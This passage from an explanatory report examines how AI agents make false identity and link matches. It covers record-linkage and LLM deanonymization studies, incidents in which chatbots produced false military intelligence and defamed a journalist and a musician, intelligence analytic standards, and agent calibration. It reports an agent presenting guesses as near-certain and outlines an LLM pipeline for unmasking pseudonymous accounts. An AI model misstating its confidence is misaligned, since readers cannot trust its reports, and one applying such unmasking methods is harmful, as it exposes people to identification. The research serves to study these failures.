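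Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake shows why agreement between two models is weak confirmation. Both models saw the same records and could be misled by the same evidence. Choi had also selected the pairs because they shared co-authors, so having two co-authors in common was no evidence of which pairs were real matches. An agent makes the same mistake if it finds a second Marsh by searching Daniel Marsh's business partners and then counts those partners as evidence that the two are the same man.

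### Files that grow

A research agent usually compares a new record with everything it has already collected about a person, not just a single record. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that this makes models accept more false matches. They used French companies that had won public contracts, whose official registration numbers show which records belong together. They gave each model a new record and one to sixteen verified records of a company, and asked whether the new record belonged to the same company.

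When Claude Sonnet 5 was given one verified record, it wrongly accepted 0.5% of the records from companies with similar names, compared with 24.5% when it was given sixteen. Recall also rose, from 11% to 71%. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" therefore fell from about 22 to about 3. Six open-weight models showed the same pattern, with false-match rates rising by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

A likely reason is that sixteen records contain more details that a new record could match. One may have the same town, another may share part of the name, and a third may have the same legal form, even if none of the three is a convincing match by itself. Repeating the first record sixteen times did not have this effect.

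One false merger also made others more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from a different company, then showed the models a second record from that company. With reasoning on, Sonnet 5 accepted the second record in about 25% of cases, compared with 13% when the file had no false record. If the lender's agent puts the D. Marsh notice in Daniel Marsh's file, it will probably be more likely to add D. Marsh's other records.

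The growth effect disappeared for Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose full addresses already identified them. Setting the threshold using examples with known answers helps when records are less distinctive. For five of the six open-weight models, this raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 compared with matching against only the first record, with no detectable loss of precision. Han and colleagues could not test this method on the Claude models, which do not output the probabilities behind their answers.

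### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Matching is harder when the records are ordinary writing and one of them has no name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could link pseudonymous accounts to real people. To know the correct matches without exposing anyone, they mostly used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers.

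In the first test, an agent with web search received profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. It identified 226 correctly, named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on 86. (These counts add up to 337, not 338.) Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

The second test was larger and did not use the open web. The program had to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. In outline, it summarised what each person had revealed, found the most similar accounts, and had a language model choose one or abstain. A second model then checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. Lermen and colleagues accepted only matches that scored above a threshold, so they could set the precision they wanted and measure recall at that level.

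| Required precision | Recall | Correct matches | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.2% | about 535 | about 59 |
| 98% | 50.0% | about 494 | about 10 |
| 99% | 45.1% | about 445 | 4 or 5 |

The strictest threshold excluded about 90 correct matches and about 55 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the result could expose or accuse someone. A program that only compared the summaries for similarity, without a model to reason about them, had just 4.4% recall at 99% precision.

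The 99% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on four or five errors. A few more mistakes among the most confident answers would require a higher threshold and reduce recall considerably. Lermen and colleagues report 33% recall at 99% precision in a separate analysis of the same data.

In the same study, recall at 90% precision fell as the candidate pool grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with all 89,000. A larger pool contains more people who resemble the right one, so the program has to abstain more often to keep the same precision. If recall fell by about nine percentage points with each further tenfold increase, it would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size.

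### Queries without a match

These headline results are limited because every query had a true match. All 338 people in the agent test had a LinkedIn profile to find, and all 987 in the larger test had an account in the pool. In a real investigation, the person behind an account may have no public profile, and the person an agent is looking for may not be in the database. In either case, the agent should abstain, because any name it gives is a false positive.

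Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people it could find. It identifies 67 of them if its recall is the same as in the first test. If it also still names a wrong person in 7.4% of all searches (25 of 338), it produces 74 wrong names. Its precision is 67 / (67 + 74), or about 47%, instead of 90%.

The next table extends this calculation and adds the larger test at its strictest threshold, where wrong matches made up about 0.46% of queries.

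| Queries with a true match | Precision of the agent | Precision at the strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

A strict threshold therefore helps most when matches are rare. But the figures in both columns are correct only if the rate of wrong guesses stays constant as the share of true matches falls, which neither test checked.

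Lermen and colleagues examined the problem in a separate experiment. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, with a year's gap between them. The program had to find the later profile for each earlier one in a pool of 10,000. They then added 5,000 earlier profiles with no counterpart in the pool. Their formula for precision is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + b × w + (1 − b) × g)

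where b is the base rate (here the share of queries with a match), r is recall, w is the share of matchable queries that get a wrong answer, and g is the share of unmatchable queries that get any answer at all. The first term in the denominator counts correct answers, and the other two count the wrong ones.

The reported recall at 90% precision never fell below 9%, even if only one query in 10,000 had a match. This would be impressive, but 5,000 queries without a match are far too few to establish it. In a million queries at that match rate, 100 would have a match, and finding 9% of them means nine correct answers. For 90% precision, the program could give only one wrong answer in the million.

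Even if none of the 5,000 unmatchable queries got an answer at the strictest setting, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.06%, since 3/n is the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of an error that never occurs in n trials. At 0.06%, precision would be about 1.5% instead of 90%. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million unmatchable queries without a wrong answer. With 9% recall, the experiment can support 90% precision only if at least 6% of the queries have a match. Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion about rare matches a conjecture, and they tested it only on simpler versions of the program.

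### Does a low rate of wrong guesses carry over?

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in real use, because people who link their own accounts are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use, because a well-calibrated program should be no more likely to guess wrongly on an ordinary profile than on a test profile.

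Their own smaller tests give some reason to doubt that the rate of wrong identifications is constant, though the samples are small. The agent named the wrong person for 5 of 25 Reddit users from academic forums (20%) and 1 of 36 from a career forum (3%).

The rate could rise when there is no match, because the agent has no correct candidate to choose over a wrong one. In the Hacker News test, the agent failed to identify 111 people and named someone else for 25 of them, or 23%. If it also named someone for 23% of unmatchable queries, and one query in ten had a match, its precision would be about 24%, half the figure in the table. But people without a public profile may write less about themselves, which could lead the agent to abstain more. If it answered only 1% of the unmatchable queries, precision would be about 80%.

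Calibration also depends on the base rate, so an agent that is well calibrated in one test can be overconfident when matches are rarer. An agent that gave every answer in the first test a confidence of 90% would have been perfectly calibrated. If one query in ten had a match, and the agent kept the same confidence and the same rate of wrong guesses, its answers would be right only 47% of the time.

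A model's own confidence can be a useful filter for false matches. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave models 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. Only 18% to 45% of the names suggested by the six strongest setups with web search were right, partly because a model could suggest several names for one interview. Among names that the models marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

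But the same filter did not work for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its confidence was "very high" and only 44% when it was "high". Without web search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers dropped from 99% to 55%. An investigator who changes the model or its tools therefore has to test the threshold again. These interviews all concerned people with public pages, so this test did not measure how often the models would name somebody when there was nobody to find.

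Results from real interviews suggest that findable people can be a small minority. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in 1,250 anonymised interviews published by Anthropic, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches from the same collection. The agents must have missed some people, so the true share is higher. If 4% of participants were findable, an agent with the Hacker News agent's recall and rate of wrong guesses would have a precision of about 27%.

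### Better matching and more searches

Better matching may not reduce the number of false connections if it leads to more searches. A bank has to screen its customers whatever method it uses, so a better matcher doesn't change the number of searches. If the bank replaces its rule-based matcher with GPT-4o, the number of false matches per 10,000 non-matching pairs falls from about 6,200 to 390, and its reviewers can spend more time on each. The main drawback is that language models are slower. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model took about 70 seconds per pair on Smith and colleagues' equipment, which is too long for checking payments as they happen.

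Cost used to limit how many searches were done for the people behind anonymous accounts. Suppose a human investigator spends three hours on each account and charges 50 dollars an hour, while an agent search costs 2.50 dollars. A budget of 6,000 dollars would then pay for 40 human investigations or 2,400 agent searches. If both name the wrong person 7.4% of the time, the investigator would make about 3 false identifications and the agent about 178. The agent's error rate would have to be 60 times lower than the investigator's to produce only 3. Even at the strictest threshold, where the error rate is 0.46%, the agent would make about 11.

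The agent would also identify many more people correctly, which helps if they are fraudsters. But a correct match can also do harm. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use such tools to identify dissidents and journalists, and did not release their code or data.

Cheap searches probably also lower precision, because they change which accounts people investigate. People usually choose accounts with promising clues if each one takes three hours to investigate, but someone who can search every account on a forum for a few dollars each will include many whose owners cannot be found. Any name the agent gives for those accounts is wrong.

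## AI-made false connections in use: a Chinese ship, a court reporter and a musician

The wrong names in those experiments harmed nobody, but similar errors in ordinary use led US forces to prepare to board a ship and concert organisers to cancel a musician's show. In another case, a chatbot falsely called a journalist a child abuser.

### The ship that supposedly carried nuclear components

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That article, with details from *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), describes the episode in five steps.

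1. Question. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which directs US special forces in that region, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. Combination. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.
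3. Formatting. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. Circulation. The report went out within the military, and commanders began to prepare an interception.
5. Late check. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not all of them described every detail. The long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows which sources supported which details.

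| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The analyst's exact question and the chatbot's full answer are not public.

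Without those records, nobody outside the government can tell what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination and says the chatbot made up its conclusion. It may have, but it could also have attached a genuine report about another shipment to this ship, which would be misbinding. Or it could have read an item on the manifest correctly but misjudged its purpose. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used both to enrich uranium and to package food. Nearly all shipments of them are harmless, so even a fairly accurate chatbot would raise mostly false alarms about them.

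Mixing open and secret sources makes such an error harder to notice. Suppose the intercepted signals showed only where the ship was going, and the claim about its cargo came from a web page. A reader who knows the report uses signals intelligence may trust the whole conclusion as if it came from an intercept. To prevent this, the analyst would have to state which source supports the cargo claim.

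### A standard format and a late check

As Schuler notes, the familiar format apparently made the chatbot's finding look like conventional intelligence. Readers had some reason to trust the format, because such reports took time and training when people wrote them by hand, and an analyst who did that work had probably also checked the sources.

Suppose 90% of properly checked findings used to appear in the standard format, but only 10% of unchecked ones did. The format would have had a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a finding having been checked. If AI can put any finding into that format within seconds, both shares approach 100% and the ratio falls to 1. The format then provides no evidence of checking, but readers who learned to trust it may still do so.

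The officials who stopped the operation examined the intelligence behind the report and seem to have needed no new evidence about the ship. Somebody could have examined that intelligence before the report circulated or before any aircraft took off. The Arar case shows how an unsupported label can become more serious as agencies pass it on, but here the claim was already at its most serious when it left the analyst.

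The safeguards arguably worked, since nobody boarded the ship, but a check just before armed action is a poor main safeguard because a less dramatic false report would probably never get one. The Maritime Executive describes the result as merely a misuse of resources and says the ship continued its voyage. It also says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident with China. The source who thought the report "almost started a war" was predicting what a boarding would lead to, and it might have led only to a protest.

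It would also have to be extremely reliable if AI-assisted reports became common. A US defence strategy announced in January 2026 aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. If 1% of them, or 30,000 people, each wrote one AI-assisted report a week, and one report in 10,000 contained an error this serious, there would be 156 such errors a year. Later checks that caught 99% of them would still miss one or two a year.

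Officials defend rapid adoption by saying that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary. Those are reasons to use AI to read and sort intelligence, but claims that could start a conflict still need to be checked. Schuler reports that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also mentioned comparable earlier errors, but it gives no details.

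### Official responses, and many copies of one story

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not give CNN their own account. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. The senators wanted them to examine this episode and a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated geographical data, and to look for serious failures that the government had not disclosed.

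The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, for AI errors or human ones. A requirement to name the source of each important claim and the person who checked it would be easier to enforce.

In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to President Trump about the use of AI chatbots. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They wrote that the near-miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China".

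Neither letter independently confirms what happened. The senators relied on public reporting and wrote only of "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS points out that the material they released did not establish the failures. The news articles are also based on CNN's reporting. An agent that searched for the episode could easily find ten pages about it and count them as ten sources, although nearly everything in them comes from the same few anonymous people.

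Copies can also introduce new errors. CNN wrote that officials examined a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and discovered the use of AI. In its version, The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst discovered it. This is misbinding of a role, because the article credits the person who made the mistake with catching it. An agent that read only this article would repeat the error.

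### Martin Bernklau: the reporter as the criminal

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent many years reporting on trials around Tübingen. In August 2024 the German public broadcaster SWR reported that he had entered his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on bereaved people. It also gave his real address and telephone number.

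Copilot identified Bernklau correctly but got his role wrong. His name appeared with such crimes because he had written about them. The model probably associated his name with the events in his articles and failed to distinguish author from defendant.

Court reporters are especially exposed to this error. Suppose a journalist has covered 500 trials, each with a different defendant. A program that relied on co-occurrence alone would connect the journalist with 500 crimes, far more than any of the defendants. Judges, lawyers and expert witnesses face the same problem. A stricter identity check would not help, because the name, town and profession may all be correct.

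The accurate details could make the false ones more convincing. A reader who recognised Bernklau's address would have had good evidence that the answer was about him, but no evidence that he had committed a crime. The address also put him in more danger, because anyone who believed the accusation would know where to find him.

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue it because they could not identify a person who had made the statements. Bavaria's data protection authority then contacted Microsoft. The false statements disappeared but returned within days.

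A chatbot's false claim is harder to correct than a newspaper's because the chatbot composes a new answer each time, and removing one answer does not change the associations that produced it. The company that runs the chatbot can block a person's name, but that also blocks accurate answers about them. It can instead filter out particular accusations, although the same claim may return in different words. European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but that right is hard to apply when no stored sentence contains the error.

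### Ashley MacIsaac: another man's convictions

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to perform for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. According to Canadian news reports, the organisers cancelled the concert after reading a Google AI Overview, an automatic summary that appears above ordinary search results. The summary contained false claims that MacIsaac had convictions for sexual offences and was on the national sex offender registry.

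The claims apparently came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. As in the merger of Daniel Marsh with D. Marsh, two people were treated as one, so a reader had to check which MacIsaac the articles described.

MacIsaac's fame may have contributed to the error. Suppose 95% of web pages that mention a MacIsaac are about the fiddler. A program that always assumes the name means him will be right on 95% of those pages. But if he has no criminal record and the other 5% include every report of a MacIsaac's conviction, the program will wrongly attribute all of those convictions to him. A program can therefore have a low average error rate and still be wrong on the pages where a mistake does the most harm.

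The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac. Google replied that its summaries change frequently, and that it uses cases where they misinterpret web content or miss context to improve its systems. MacIsaac talked at the time about possible legal action. The false summary later disappeared.

He found out about the summary because the organisers told him their reason. If an employer, landlord or festival had read it and quietly chosen someone else, he would have had no chance to object. The correction would not have reached them either, because people who read a search summary get no notice when it changes.

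### What the readers could check

The three cases needed different checks, and the people who relied on the answers had different access to the evidence.

| | Ship | Bernklau | MacIsaac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong cargo; exact cause unknown | Right person, wrong role | Wrong person |
| Evidence available to readers | A standard report; its sources were partly secret | Copilot usually links to web pages | AI Overviews usually link to web pages |
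| First known check | By officials, just before the boarding | By Bernklau himself | After the organisers had cancelled |
| Correction | The military stopped the operation | The claims disappeared, then returned | The summary changed and the organisers apologised |

The concert organisers probably had the easiest check. Before cancelling, they could have looked for a first name, age or photograph on the linked pages, or telephoned MacIsaac. Readers of the military report may have had to ask for restricted material, yet somebody checked the report before acting on it, presumably because boarding a foreign ship is so obviously risky. Cancelling the concert treated an innocent man as a sex offender, but it may have seemed a cautious step that needed less proof.

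Links help only if readers use them to check the right claim. In Bernklau's case, the linked page might have been an article about a child abuse trial with his name at the top. A reader who looked only for the name and the crime would have found both. The reader also needed to check whether he was the defendant or the author. The same confusion of relevance with role appeared in the experiments on misbinding.

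Some people can also get an error corrected much more easily than others. The military could halt its own operation within minutes. Bernklau was a journalist and MacIsaac a well-known musician, so both could attract press coverage, but Bernklau's first correction still did not last. Someone without a public profile would have to notice the error, work out which company was responsible and persuade it to act.

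### Why incidents do not give an error rate

Three striking cases cannot show how often chatbots make false connections. The number of incidents that reach the public is roughly

reported incidents = answers × error rate × share noticed × share reported

and only the left side is visible in the news. Suppose one service gives 10 million answers about people and falsely accuses someone in 100 of them. If people notice a tenth of the errors and the press reports a fifth of those, two stories appear. A service that makes 1,000 such errors in the same number of answers would also produce two stories if people noticed 2% of them and the press reported a tenth of those.

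The press is also more likely to report errors that are dramatic, provable and harmful to people who can speak publicly. The public learned of the near-boarding months later, and only because people familiar with it spoke to CNN. An equally serious error that officials kept secret or never noticed would not appear in any collection of incidents.

To measure the rate, researchers would have to check a random sample of answers against reliable records. They would also need to report results separately for people with common names, people with famous namesakes and people who write about crime, because the rate in these groups could be many times higher even if the average over all users was low.

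## How a research agent should calibrate and report a connection

The lender who asked about Daniel Marsh needs to know how likely a reported connection is, what evidence supports it and what would show it's wrong. Intelligence analysts and human rights investigators already have rules for reporting these things. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents judge their own answers, though rarely on questions like the lender's.

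### Rules for human analysts

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. The current rules grew partly out of a failure in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered regular checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly.

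Directive 203 gives each expression of likelihood a numerical range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

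The scale suits forecasts better than link analysis. A pair of names in the lender's search had a 0.1% prior chance of a real tie, which is below the scale's lowest range. An agent that searches for rare links therefore needs to report numbers as well as words.

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. The directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. An analyst can write that a match is unlikely, then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because no record gives a date of birth. However, the two are not fully independent. An estimate of 99% leaves almost no room for error, so it makes little sense to combine it with low confidence.

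Analysts must also describe their sources, separate their own assumptions from what the sources report, and assess plausible alternatives. Where appropriate, they should name the evidence that would change their judgment. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires every version of a covered report to include source details. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes a separate standard for open-source material.

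The Admiralty code grades a source and its information separately. British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. A letter rates the source's record from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it. A number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A research agent should probably give most unfamiliar websites an F.

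People find it hard to grade the source and the information separately. Baker and colleagues (1968) found that analysts mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Samet (1975) had US Army captains interpret the codes in two different tasks, and about a third of their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent between the tasks. A good grade also doesn't establish whom a record describes. The 2012 notice about "D. Marsh" could deserve an A1 and still refer to any of 340 men.

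The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), covers online evidence of war crimes and human rights violations. Investigators should save each page's address, source code and a full image, because pages change or disappear. Their written reports should set out the question, methods, work done, sources, any gaps and findings, include exculpatory information, and separate facts from opinions. An agent could easily follow most of these rules, since it can record every search as it goes.

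### Experiments with readers and analysts

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether 924 people understood the terms in Directive 203 as intended. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up note did not help much. An agent should therefore print the range beside the term, not in a key at the end.

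Analysis of competing hypotheses, a popular method for comparing explanations developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, has done less well. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This ought to expose weak evidence, such as a shared accountant, which is consistent with both fraud and ordinary business.

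*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better than the training, cutting the average error by 61%.

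An agent should still write down the best innocent explanation for a connection, because a reader can check it. But filling in a grid of hypotheses is no evidence that the resulting probability is right.

### Combining evidence

An agent can combine its evidence by multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) by the likelihood ratio of each independent item. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, two independent items with a ratio of 20 each give odds of 400 to 1,000, or a probability of about 29%. If one item copies the other, only one ratio counts, and the odds are 20 to 1,000, or a probability of about 2%.

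Even a modest chance of copying matters. Suppose a source would report the link 80% of the time if it is real and 4% of the time if it is not, which gives the ratio of 20. If there is a 10% chance that the second source simply repeated the first, its ratio is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.82 / 0.136

or about 6, and the final probability drops from 29% to 11%. With a 50% chance of copying, the second ratio is only 1.7 and the probability about 3%.

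The agent should therefore trace each claim back to its origin before counting it. *Show Your Work*, pangearesearch's commentary on Directive 206, points out that the directive tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that is usable. The agent can follow citations backwards, compare dates and look for shared wording. A shared mistake is especially good evidence of a common origin, because two writers working separately would rarely make the same one. All items with a common origin should count as one source, including the many articles that repeated CNN's story about the Chinese ship.

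This search for an origin may fail. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" because someone may have deleted an earlier version or shared it in a private group. If the agent cannot tell whether two items are independent, it should calculate the result under each assumption and report the range.

### Estimating the prior

The prior for an identity claim usually comes from the candidate pool. In the Marsh example, the pool gives odds of 1 to 339 that D. Marsh is Daniel Marsh. If the pool may be incomplete, the agent should enlarge it.

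For a business tie or a shared crime, someone has to estimate how common such ties are. The best way to do this is to draw random pairs from the same kind of file, investigate them fully and count the real ties. The pairs have to resemble those in the search. Haulage directors do business with each other more often than randomly chosen adults do, so a prior based on the whole population would be too low for them.

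The agent must also exclude details in its search query from the evidence for a connection. If the query included Daniel Marsh's town, a matching town does not count.

Estimates of the prior are often rough, but if the agent leaves the prior out, a reader who sees "two sources support the link" will probably assume one much higher than one in a thousand. When the prior is uncertain, the agent can show how the probability of a link depends on it. Two independent items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, give a probability of 80% if the prior odds are 1 to 100, and 4% if they are 1 to 10,000.

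### Measuring calibration

To learn whether an agent's probabilities mean anything, someone has to compare them with known answers. A reliability table groups findings by stated confidence and shows how many in each group were right. Here is an invented one for 100 findings:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
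| 30% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of findings in each group. In this table it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.145.

An agent can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between findings. Sixty of the 100 findings were right, so an agent that gave every finding 60% confidence would have an error of zero. A second measure, the AUC, tests ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right finding received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

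For a report, precision at a threshold is often the most practical figure. If the agent in the table reports only findings with at least 95% confidence, 40 of its 50 findings are right, a precision of 80%. Those 40 are two-thirds of the 60 real connections, a recall of 67%. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises recall to 92% and cuts precision to 69%. Scorers should merge duplicates first, because Gupta and colleagues found that research agents often inflate their lists by counting one entity several times.

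The test also needs cases with no true connection. Zhan and colleagues made 25 of their 100 tasks unanswerable by altering a detail in answerable questions. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes tests with an invented entity, and others in which several organisations publish the same report but some leave out the figure the agent has to find. For link analysis, a tester could ask about people who share a fraudster's name when records clearly show they are not the fraudster.

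If real links are rarer in use than in the test, the agent's stated confidence should be lowered. For example, if half the pairs in the test had a real link and the agent's 90% findings were right nine times in ten, the odds that such a finding was correct were 9:1. If only one pair in 100 has a real link in use, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99. Assuming the evidence is otherwise equally reliable, the odds that a 90% finding is correct fall to 9:99, or 1:11, which is a probability of about 8%.

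### How confident agents are, and how often they are right

Agents in published tests mostly overrate themselves. The table compares their average stated confidence with their success rate.

| Agent and task | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent on hard web questions, halfway through | 77% | 31% |
| The same agent at the end | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex on programming tasks | 73% | 35% |
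| Gemini 3 Pro on programming tasks | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks | 61% | 27% |

The search figures come from *Last Step Matters* (2026). Its calibration error was about as large as the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the agent was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports the programming results, from 100 tasks on which models assessed finished work.

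Newer models differ in how well they are calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol answered questions with an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Across two versions of the test, one with the evidence harder to find, it gave 47 wrong answers, 43 of them with a stated confidence of at least 90%. When it did not know the answer, it usually guessed and presented the guess as nearly certain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version and mildly overconfident on the harder one.

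Searching the web may make agents overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open-weight model that answered from memory with versions that could search, using only questions that all the versions got wrong. Average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% in the version trained to use it on one set of questions, and from 86% to 97% on another. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87% on one set. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ because search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while code gives a definite result.

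This does not mean that agents should search less, since the trained version also answered 43% of the first set correctly, instead of 16%. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents on forecasting, found that search helped consistently in sport and macroeconomics but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science. It also cites work in which search improved calibration on general questions. So an agent's confidence after a search needs testing on the kind of question the agent will face.

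### Improving stated confidence

It seems to matter when an agent states its confidence. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, asked search agents for a confidence score after their last search and again after writing an answer. The earlier score was better calibrated in all four models they compared. The agents' internal activity at that earlier point also predicted correctness better, although the later score sometimes ranked answers slightly better.

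Xu and colleagues then trained three small models to improve both calibration error and AUC. For the main model, average calibration error over eight sets of questions fell from 0.518 to 0.178, and AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.71. Accuracy stayed at about 37%. A simpler method, which rescaled the original model's confidence after training, reached an even lower error of 0.151, but its AUC was only 0.54. It lowered the model's confidence but did little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

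The reward in this training equals (2q − 1) × c, where q is the correctness of the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is the stated confidence, kept between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent with a 60% chance of being right earns the most by stating 90%, and one with a 40% chance by stating 10%, so the reward encourages the agent to sort answers into two groups but not to state intermediate probabilities. With a penalty based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, the agent does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Xuan and colleagues tested rewards built on squared differences and cut calibration error by up to 68%.

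Investigators who cannot retrain a model can still correct its stated confidence. They collect findings with known answers and replace each confidence level with the share of findings at that level that proved right. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used a version of this method in which a higher stated confidence never maps to a lower probability. This cut calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029 on a set of factual questions, but there the model was judging whether it could answer without searching. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but cannot serve as a probability until recalibrated.

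A critical second review can also reduce overconfidence, but not eliminate it. In the programming tests, a standard review gave 72% of the failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success. Instructing the reviewing model to look for faults lowered that share to 45%.

### Teaching an agent to abstain

Ordinary training gives a search agent little reason to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) explains that most such agents earn one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so a guess can never score worse than "not enough information". If a wrong answer lost k points and abstaining scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeded k / (1 + k). The penalty would have to be nine points to make an agent abstain whenever that probability was below 90%.

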